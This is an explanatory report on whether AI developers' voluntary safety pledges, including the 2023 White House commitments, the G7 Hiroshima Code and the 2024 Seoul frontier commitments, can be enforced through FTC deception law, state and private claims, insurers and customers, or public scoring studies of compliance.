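# Legal and governance scholars on whether AI companies' voluntary commitments can be enforced

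## What AI companies have pledged and what enforcing a pledge would mean

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public statement, not required by law, that a company will act in a certain way. Since 2023 the leading developers of artificial intelligence have given governments several pledges, mostly about how they will test, secure and report on their most capable models. The best known are the commitments that the Biden White House obtained in July 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 summit in Seoul. The G7 governments also wrote a voluntary code of conduct for such companies in October 2023. None of these texts assigns a regulator to enforce it. Legal and governance scholars disagree about whether this leaves the pledges without force, partly because they use "enforceable" to mean different things.

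### Soft law and binding law

Lawyers class such pledges as soft law. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. The definition covers private standards, codes of conduct, professional guidelines and certification programmes. Binding law consists of statutes and regulations, such as the European Union's AI Act, whose breach carries a legal penalty or remedy.

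Marchant argued that soft law was necessary because AI changes faster than agencies can write rules (scholars call this the pacing problem), many of its risks fall outside any existing agency's jurisdiction, and governments hesitate to burden an industry in which they compete with one another. Companies and standards bodies can adopt and revise soft law quickly and apply it across borders. Marchant still called it second best, because only careful firms comply, a firm can sign up just to look responsible, and the wording is often too general for anyone to measure compliance. Marchant also predicted in 2019 that no comprehensive regulation of AI would arrive for some time. The EU had none until 2024, and the United States still has none at the federal level.

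Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* is more hopeful, describing soft law as a "living laboratory" in which governments and companies try out ideas such as transparency requirements before legislators write them into statute. Pasqua concedes that compliance in the meantime depends on reputation and public scrutiny, and that this may be too little where the risks are high.

### The White House commitments

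Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first round of White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple brought the total to sixteen in July 2024, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records. The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight pledges. The companies undertook to:

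- red-team their models, meaning that staff and outside experts try to make them do harm or fail;
- work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against hackers and disloyal insiders;
- give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, by watermarks or records of origin;
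- report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
- prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these pledges are much more precise than others. Under the pledge on reporting flaws, companies commit to "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses", or to adding AI to their existing bug bounty programmes. Anyone can look up whether a company has done so. The pledge on societal risks includes a general commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", but it specifies no budget, headcount or reporting line that could be used to check whether a team has been empowered.

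In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the sixteen companies an average score of 53%. The White House wording contained no test for whether a company had done enough, so they first had to break the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The indicator for the clause on trust and safety teams was only whether the company empowers them, so the scorers had to work out their own criteria.

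The scope of the pledges changed between the first two rounds. In July, pledges that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. A company behind the leaders could have released model after model without owing a safety report on any of them. In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the threshold became the company's own most advanced model. That makes more sense for a firm like Salesforce, which was not competing at the frontier, because its next flagship is covered even if it is well behind OpenAI's. A smaller, cheaper model that is less capable than the company's best is still not covered.

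Other edits in September loosened the wording. Red-teamers were now to consider weapons and cyber risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The edits also added a proviso about privacy law and contractual obligations to the passages on red-teaming and information sharing. Anyone who accuses a company of breaking a White House pledge has to establish which wording applies and whether it covers the model.

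In both versions, the same clause says that companies "intend" to keep to the commitments until binding rules on largely the same subjects take effect. The Biden administration presented the commitments as a stopgap, calling them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" in the July document and "an important bridge to government action" in September. An executive order in October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their red-teaming results. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the pledges. Congress has passed no general AI statute since, so the commitments still apply if the clause refers to American rules. However, the clause does not name a country, and a company with European customers could argue that the AI Act has already replaced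 some of the commitments.

### The Hiroshima Code

The G7's code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan led as G7 chair in 2023. G7 leaders welcomed the code that October (G7, 2023). *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes it as one of four parts of a package that the G7's digital ministers endorsed on 1 December 2023. The other three are guiding principles, an OECD report on generative AI and joint projects. By mid-2024, a wider "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions supported the process.

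The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions. Most resemble commitments on the White House list: testing for risks, public reporting, information sharing, security for model weights, watermarking, safety research and work on global problems. Some descriptions of risk use nearly the same wording, including the one about models that copy themselves. The G7 went further on monitoring after release, asking developers to look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse. It also added actions on risk-management policies, which companies should disclose; on international technical standards; and on data quality, personal data and intellectual property.

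Unlike the White House text, which companies signed, the Hiroshima Code has no list of signatories. Governments wrote it as "voluntary guidance" and called on organisations to follow it, though it mentions organisations that "may endorse" it. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, observed that the companies in the Seoul group had not explicitly endorsed or signed the code. A company that never accepted the code's recommendations does not break a promise by ignoring them. The wording makes this slightly less clear, because although most of the code says what organisations "should" do or "are encouraged" to do, a few sentences have them "commit" to things. A company makes a statement of its own only when it describes its practices publicly, for instance in the questionnaire that the OECD launched for this purpose in February 2025.

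Like the White House text, the G7 code is explicitly a stopgap, for organisations to follow while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. Unlike the White House, the G7 also promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools that would help organisations stay accountable.

### The Seoul commitments and later pledges

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Pistillo and Stix count nine that had already signed at the White House. The others were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

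The companies' main commitment was to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the deadline as the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025, and mentions that 17 Chinese developers made similar commitments around the same time. A few companies already had such policies, including Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy) and OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework).

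AGORA's unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what a framework should contain. The company names thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and describes what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a stronger promise than anything in the White House text. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", so it writes much of the standard by which others will judge it.

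Under the Seoul pledge, companies may also withhold information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check their adherence. Their approaches "may evolve in the future" if they publish the changes and the reasons. A company can therefore loosen its framework considerably and still keep its pledge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes this freedom to revise, citing a change to Anthropic's policy that outside observers called a significant weakening and that the company made without consulting the government or safety researchers.

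The US government turned to voluntary commitments again in 2026. In August, leading developers agreed to a voluntary arrangement for government review of frontier models, and the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which provides for internal controls, outside assessment and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," as quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*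 (2026).

### Four senses of "enforceable"

If a company promised the White House a bounty programme for its AI systems and never set one up, whether that promise was enforceable would depend on what "enforceable" means.

To most people, enforcing a pledge means that a regulator or a court can penalise a company for breaking it. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* described the commitments in July 2023 as "not enforceable" in this sense. That was right about the text itself, which creates no offence, fine or right to sue. A more general law might still apply, such as the one that lets the US Federal Trade Commission act against companies that mislead consumers.

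Enforceable can also mean that outsiders can detect a breach. They could easily spot the missing bounty programme, but poor protection of model weights would be harder to detect because companies have good security reasons to keep their safeguards private. From outside, a careful firm that publishes nothing looks the same as a negligent one, and only verification, a check by someone other than the company, would tell them apart. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues note that, apart from the pledge on public reporting, companies did not promise to publish evidence of what they had done. Compliance with the review framework of August 2026 is even harder for the public to check, because the public has never seen its terms.

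Third parties can also put pressure on companies by imposing consequences for a breach, which Marchant calls indirect enforcement. An insurer can refuse liability cover to a company without a proper risk programme, as some insurers did with nanotechnology, and business partners or research funders can require compliance with a code before they sign a contract or award a grant. Courts can also play a role when somebody has been hurt. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry legal force through the law of negligence, because judges ask what a reasonable developer would have done, which may be more than developers commonly do. The claim would be for the injury, and the standard would help to show how much care the company owed. A court would have no negligence claim to decide if a broken promise injured nobody, as with the missing bounty programme.

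Finally, a legislature can turn the promise into a legal duty, as California did for published safety frameworks with SB 53 in 2025. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* anticipated that regulators might take over the content of such frameworks. A court would then enforce the statute rather than the promise, and the statute will usually apply only to later conduct and only to the companies and subjects it covers.

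Some scholars argue that existing law already covers pledges, because a company can be liable for misleading the public or failing to take reasonable care. Others look to publicity and regular reporting, which can hold companies to their word if customers, investors and governments act on what they learn. Sceptics, including researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, say that only legislation can make pledges enforceable. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, the researchers considered evaluating models "meaningless" without the power to block dangerous ones.

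## Whether existing law can punish a broken pledge

The White House commitments contain no penalty, so a company can be punished for breaking one only under an existing law that covers the conduct. In the United States the main candidate is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It gives the FTC its deception authority, the power to act against companies that mislead consumers.

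### The case that the FTC can enforce the commitments

Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce the pledges, contrary to the common view that nobody could. The law firm published it on 25 July 2023, four days after the first seven companies made their commitments. The firm knows the agency well, having hired several former senior FTC officials, including a former director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection (Kelley Drye, *Jessica Rich and Laura Riposo VanDruff, Two Former Senior FTC Officials*). Marchant had suggested in 2019 that the FTC could act against any company that publicly adopts a code of conduct and then ignores it.

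Kelley Drye pointed out that senior people from each company had publicly affirmed the commitments at the White House. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI then wrote about them on their own websites. The FTC can act on a promise to consumers wherever a company makes it, including in a blog post or a public forum. The firm conceded that many of the pledges were vague or concerned the future, but thought the FTC could already act on at least two: the promises to test models internally and externally and to report their capabilities and limitations.

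The best precedents involve data transfers. Under the US-EU Safe Harbor and its successor, Privacy Shield, American companies could receive Europeans' personal data if they pledged to follow a set of privacy principles. The FTC brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply, and in June 2014 it approved settlements with fourteen of them. Kelley Drye also cited FTC actions against Google in 2012 and the prescription-discount company GoodRx in 2023 as examples of the agency challenging claims to follow the advertising industry's own code.

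These companies had made false statements about what they were already doing. A company that signs a White House pledge and then does nothing has broken a promise, which is slightly different. Two other law firms differed that July on what could get a company into trouble. In *Busy Week in AI* (2023), Proskauer wrote that the FTC might investigate "a false claim about compliance", while Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that failing to adhere could itself expose a company to legal risk. The FTC does count failure to perform promised services as deceptive, so Davis Wright Tremaine's broader view is defensible. The case would still be much easier against a company that had claimed to be keeping its pledge.

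Kelley Drye acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases are settlements. A company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of litigation, so the settlements are weak evidence that a judge would accept the FTC's theory if a well-funded AI developer contested it.

### The deception test

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to Congress summarising decades of cases, sets out three elements.

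The FTC must find a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, but it does not have to find that anyone was actually misled. If the claim is express, its words establish its meaning. If it is implied, the FTC looks at the whole document and the nature of the transaction, and sometimes requires outside evidence of how people understood the claim.

The FTC then considers how a consumer acting reasonably would take the claim. It looks at the net impression, which one decision described as "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". If a seller's words have two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, and a disclaimer in small print may not help. But the law does not protect people from every misunderstanding. A baker can sell Danish pastry made in America, even if a few customers believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.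 The FTC also generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration or honestly held opinions.

Finally, the claim must be material, that is, likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with claims that significantly involve health, safety or other matters a reasonable consumer would care about. Where no presumption applies, it can rely on a survey, credible testimony or the fact that products with the advertised feature cost more. Under the policy, if the FTC finds that a claim is material, it also finds that injury is likely, so it could bring a case over a missing bounty programme even if nobody had been hurt.

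### Two White House pledges under the test

Suppose a company signs the White House commitments, repeats them on its website, and two years later still has no bounty programme that covers its AI systems. The pledge is an express representation about something specific, and a reasonable reader would think that outsiders who found a flaw could claim a reward. The text gives no deadline, so the company might say it was still working on the programme, but that excuse gets weaker each year.

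Materiality would be harder to show. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to customers because a business would not pay to promote something they did not care about. That reasoning is weaker here because the company made its pledge at the White House's request. A bank choosing a model for its customer service might well want to know whether outsiders had an incentive to report flaws, but somebody using a chatbot for recipes probably would not. The FTC could argue that the pledge concerns safety, or it could commission a survey of business customers. It would have an arguable but uncertain case on these facts.

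An FTC case over the pledge on "empowering trust and safety teams" would probably fail earlier. A company that halved the team's budget could reply that a smaller team with better tools had more power, and nothing in the pledge would prove it wrong. The FTC would need an extreme case, such as a company disbanding the team while its website still advertised the commitment.

### Hedged wording and promises made to governments

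The commitments are full of words like "developing" and "prioritizing", which Kelley Drye called "wiggle room". But it argued that the FTC considers what a statement means to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer", and has brought hundreds of cases over notoriously opaque privacy policies. That argument is persuasive when a company makes a bold claim and buries the qualification, but less so for the White House text, where the hedges are often the main verbs. A company's own blog post is a better target for the FTC if it describes the pledge more plainly and confidently than the original.

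A company could also object that it made its promise to the government, whereas Section 5 protects consumers. Repeating the pledge on a public website mostly answers this objection, because customers can read it there. However, the FTC judges a statement aimed at a particular group by what that group knows, so it would read a drug advertisement for doctors as a doctor would. If a court decided that a pledge was really aimed at officials and policy specialists, it would assume that those readers notice hedges, and the net-impression argument would then help the company. The review arrangement of August 2026 is unpublished, so to bring a case over it, the FTC would need a separate public statement that misled consumers.

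A deeper problem with relying on deception law is that a company can avoid liability by promising less. Samuel Levine, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described how this happened with online privacy. In 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to recommend privacy legislation to Congress. Less than eighteen months later it dropped the idea and undertook instead to ensure that online services disclosed and followed their privacy policies. In *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation*, Levine (2023) called the choices of that period "grave mistakes". Companies had mostly been free to collect whatever data they liked as long as they disclosed it. Levine thought self-regulation could work, but only with a clear legal framework and an outside enforcer. Deception law would have the same weakness with AI pledges, because a developer that openly withdraws a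 commitment no longer misleads anyone about it. Kelley Drye said that enforcing the commitments would be no substitute for legislation.

### Where the FTC stands now

Nobody outside the FTC can make it bring a case. Kelley Drye predicted in 2023 that the agency "probably will" find ways to enforce the commitments. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) surveyed the agency's recent AI cases and included none about a safety pledge.

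The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden to ensure they did not rest on theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to revisit final orders and modify or set aside any that imposed such a burden. The first result, according to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), was the reversal of a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews in bulk. The order had banned Rytr from offering the review service, and the FTC set it aside on its own initiative on 22 December 2025. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found only one or two similar reversals in the previous two decades.

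The Rytr case shows how far the FTC's priorities have moved, but the FTC's reasoning does not rule out a case over a broken pledge. In its original complaint, the FTC blamed Rytr for what users might do with the tool. It has since held that the complaint had not alleged any deception by Rytr itself, or that Rytr had reason to know its users would break the law. In a pledge case, the FTC would be accusing a company of misleading people with its own words.

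The FTC continues to bring cases of that kind. According to the complaint cited in Mufarrige's *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026), Workado advertised that its detector could recognise AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy, although its internal tests on non-academic writing had shown 53.2%. The final order forbids unsupported claims but required no payment. Mufarrige, Levine's successor, also mentions a case closer to a safety pledge, in which the FTC alleged in September 2025 that the operators of Pornhub had deceived users about their efforts to crack down on child sexual abuse material. Like a case about red-teaming or trust and safety teams, it concerned what a company was doing to prevent harm rather than how well a product worked.

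Mufarrige also argued, as a personal view, that privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" of a product, so claims about it may be less likely to be material than claims about price. An official who thinks this about privacy could easily think it about bounty programmes, so materiality might be an obstacle in such a case. A new rule is unlikely to settle the matter either. In January 2026 Mufarrige said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

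Secrecy makes many pledges hard to check, but the FTC can order companies to provide information under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. It has sent such orders to seven providers of companion chatbots, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to learn how they evaluate and monitor harm to children and teenagers. It could send similar orders about safety testing.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, which argued that AI companies may be deceiving consumers when they distort a model's answers for undisclosed ideological ends. The argument depends on an implied promise of accuracy, which the FTC found partly in the companies' own marketing, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) called the argument "a fairly aggressive theory".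 If general marketing can amount to a promise of accurate answers, a signed commitment to test for dangerous capabilities should easily count as a representation. EFF (2026) and the advocacy group Fight for the Future, which both support action against real deception, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal because they see it as an attempt to dictate what private speakers may say.

Even a successful case might cost the company little. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's use of Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to recover money for consumers. The agency can still recover money in other ways in some cases, but not in all. Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026) reports testimony by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, about a case over intimate images in which the agency won an injunction but could not obtain millions of dollars for the victims. The most likely outcome of a successful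 case over a broken safety pledge is an order to stop making the claim.

### State law and private claims

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they may be able to sue under state consumer protection statutes, many of which allow private claims. State attorneys general can enforce those statutes whatever the FTC decides. Kelley Drye described the states' authority over deceptive statements as "virtually identical" to the FTC's. States also join federal cases, as 21 states and the District of Columbia did when they sought civil penalties in the FTC's suit against Uber over its subscriptions.

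In its proposed statement of July 2026, the FTC argues that federal law overrides state AI laws that conflict with it, and criticises Colorado's AI Act in particular. This should not stop a state from prosecuting a false statement about safety, which federal law also forbids. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, told the agency in March that the text of Section 5 does not displace any state law, and that state rules on deceptive practices remain valid unless they and Section 5 "cannot stand" together.

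Private claims may become easier as companies publish more. Lily Li, founder of the law firm Metaverse Law, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that consumers could use the disclosures required by California's SB 53 as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices. A plaintiff could then compare a company's detailed description of its testing with what the company did, instead of having to rely on a pledge signed at the White House.

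Other private claims depend on who heard the promise and what they did in response. Contract law fits the White House commitments poorly because a contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, and customers gave nothing for them. A developer that wrote the same commitment into a customer's agreement would be bound by it. Without a contract, a court can sometimes enforce a promise under a doctrine called promissory estoppel if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. A hospital that chose a model because its developer promised outside testing, and then had to replace the model, might have such a claim, but someone who merely saw the announcement on the news would not. Shareholders could sue a listed company over a false statement that mattered to investors and caused them a loss. American courts often dismiss general aspirations as puffery in these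 suits, so a false report that testing had taken place would support a claim much better than a promise to prioritise safety.

### Indirect enforcement

Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who worked together at Arizona State University, put more weight on people outside government who can give companies a reason to comply. Their *Soft Law 2.0* (2023) presented soft law as an "agile and effective" way to govern AI. An earlier article with the same main title, on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that a programme should include from the start both a reason to comply and a way to demonstrate compliance.

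The clearest success is in stem cell research. Marchant wrote in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that scientists who want to publish in a leading journal have to show they followed the field's agreed standards. The journal can require this without any legal power because it controls something the scientists want. Pressure from journals and funders should work well on university researchers, but it gives much less leverage over a company that pays for its own research and can publish the results on its own website.

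Insurers and customers are more promising enforcers of AI companies' pledges. An insurer can lose money if a client doesn't carry out its risk programme. A business customer can ask for a certificate showing that its supplier follows a particular code, and a government department could put the same condition in its procurement contracts. The supplier then owes the buyer a contractual duty, even though its original pledge was voluntary. This works only if someone competent can issue the certificate and buyers are willing to go elsewhere, and a customer that needs one of the two or three best models has little bargaining power.

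Liability law works more slowly. Courts can use voluntary standards to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and Marchant expects those from a recognised body, such as the engineering society IEEE, to be especially useful. A standard is also more persuasive once most of an industry follows it, since a pledge that most signatories ignore is not evidence of customary practice.

Few of the 634 AI soft-law programmes in Marchant and Gutierrez's database were ready for this kind of enforcement. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that the programme would deliver what it promised, Marchant reported for the Carnegie Council. The database stops at the end of 2019, before any of the pledges to governments discussed here, and most of its entries were not company pledges. According to *Soft law 2.0*, 79% were principles, recommendations or strategies, and only 16 were certification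 or voluntary programmes. The two-thirds figure also describes how the programmes were designed, not how many organisations complied.

Marchant acknowledged that guidelines might work less well for AI than for stem cells. They work better when every company has a reason to follow them, such as needing its products to work with everyone else's or gaining a better reputation. But companies would have to give up profit to follow some AI guidelines. Marchant's example was a rule against deploying ways to manipulate people. An insurer or a large customer would have to make breaking such a rule cost the company more than it earns by doing so.

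## Whether companies keep pledges that nobody enforces

A company may keep a pledge that no regulator enforces to avoid the embarrassment of being seen to break it. Publicity should work best when somebody compares companies. If one developer pays outsiders to find flaws in its models, its competitors cannot easily claim that this is impractical, and customers and potential recruits can see who has fallen behind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make this argument for public scoring in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public scoring, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

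The Corporate Accountability Index, a precedent from outside AI, has scored telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the 2018 edition, which found that the scores gave social movements clear, newsworthy material. Such material can help campaigners press companies harder, though the companies may still resist.

The best evidence on AI pledges comes from Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments and from the reports that organisations have filed under the Hiroshima Code.

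### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators from the commitments themselves. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the text asked, and zero otherwise. With sixteen companies, that made 480 scores. The researchers used only what companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

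Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The final scores were split almost evenly between ones and zeros, so two people guessing would have agreed about half the time, which makes 75.6% weaker agreement than it sounds. The researchers attribute the disagreements mostly to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents. A company and its critics would presumably disagree at least as often.

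Companies ranged widely around the 53% average. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight pledges varied even more:

| Pledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and records of origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
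| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Incentives for outsiders to report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

Companies scored well on commitments they had their own reasons to keep. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company scored a point for helping citizens understand the technology.

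The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the text. In the appendix, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have two points each out of three, and Amazon and Google have one each. That makes eight of the 48 points available, or 17%. The appendix also gives Palantir all three points by default, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models, which raises the total to eleven points, or 22.9%. The 17% figure is better because Palantir's points did not rest on any evidence about security. It is also the only one that fits the paper's statement that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

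Default points also inflate the result for watermarking. Half of the companies make no models that generate audio or images, but the researchers gave them full marks. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any pledge. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of an industry coalition that sets standards for recording where content came from, so they already had a way to comply. Without the watermarking pledge, the average across all companies would be 47%.

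The score for reporting flaws, however, is probably too low. The pledge let companies choose between new bounties or prizes and an existing bug bounty programme, but the researchers scored these as two separate indicators. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each did one of the two and scored 50% for what looks like full compliance. If either is enough, eight companies kept the pledge. The other eight had nothing that qualified: Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty programme but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

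### Disclosure and conduct

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. IBM could guard its model weights well and still score zero because it says nothing about them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it is appropriate to assess companies on their disclosures when the companies made such prominent promises and say they support transparency. They add that the method is fair because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. This is a good defence of the study as a test of accountability, but a company that discloses nothing may still have kept its promise. They also reply that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so the rest could probably disclose more without helping hackers.

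When a company discloses nothing about a pledge, that is much stronger evidence of a breach for some pledges than for others. A bounty programme, for example, works only if people who find flaws know about it. Even Anthropic, which ran one by invitation, announced it publicly. The eight companies with no publicly visible qualifying programme probably had none, and this is the study's best evidence that companies broke a White House pledge.

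The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did, because nobody scored the companies before July 2023. The researchers searched for anything a company had done since the start of that year, and some of their evidence is older, so a company can earn points by carrying on as before. For example, they gave Salesforce its point for protecting children because of its role in an industry task force, citing a source from 2019.

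The same problem affects the study's comparison between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, and other companies. The six members averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum might be helping its members comply, since it publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. But its members are also large frontier developers that may already have had more safety work to report. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September, but six of the seven were Forum members. The exception, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the later group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better.

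They make three recommendations for future commitments:

- The wording should state a specific goal and say what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- Commitments should suit each company's role. It makes little sense to ask for stronger security around model weights from a firm that hardly develops models. The White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse already gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations.
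- Companies should publish evidence that outsiders can check, for example in a transparency report six months after signing.

The last of these would help most with the missing baseline, if the report also included what the company was doing before it signed. Anthropic already has a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. But companies may describe their own record generously. Meta, for instance, claimed it had kept the pledge on information sharing by releasing material to the public, which the researchers did not count as sharing information with other companies or governments.

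### Scoring safety frameworks

At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. When Stelling and colleagues evaluated the frameworks for SaferAI that December, only twelve companies had published one. At least four of the sixteen original signatories had therefore missed the deadline by ten months, unless they had published something the researchers did not count. This is easier to call a breach than most of the zeros in the White House study, because the companies had promised a public document by a fixed date.

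Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These scores measure how much a company has promised and how precisely, not whether it keeps its promises. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

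Their results are still discouraging for anyone who relies on peer pressure. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap is widest in risk governance, where the best combined score is 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Other industries have long had models for this practice, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for leaving it out.

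Some companies had also weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. This arguably breaks the Seoul pledge, which requires companies to give reasons for any change. Several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, so a company can use a competitor's lower standards to justify lowering its own. Comparison with competitors can therefore make companies either more or less careful.

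### The first Hiroshima reports

The Hiroshima reporting framework is designed to rely on publicity. Organisations answer 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects including risk evaluation, security, content authentication and safety research. The OECD publishes the answers but does not assess them. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page.

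The most favourable reading came from *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a post on the OECD's own blog that does not represent the organisation's official view. It drew on *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports, and called the framework "a quiet but significant revolution". It said that transparency "is becoming a norm, not an exception". It also reported that several participants had found the exercise useful internally, because technical, legal and executive staff had to work out who was responsible for what.

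The internal benefit is plausible, and a company could gain it even if nobody read the report. The claim about a new norm is much harder to support with 20 organisations that chose to take part. The first batch included a preparatory school in South Korea but not Meta, which had helped to develop the questionnaire. Because the Hiroshima Code has no signatories, nobody can list the companies that should have reported but did not.

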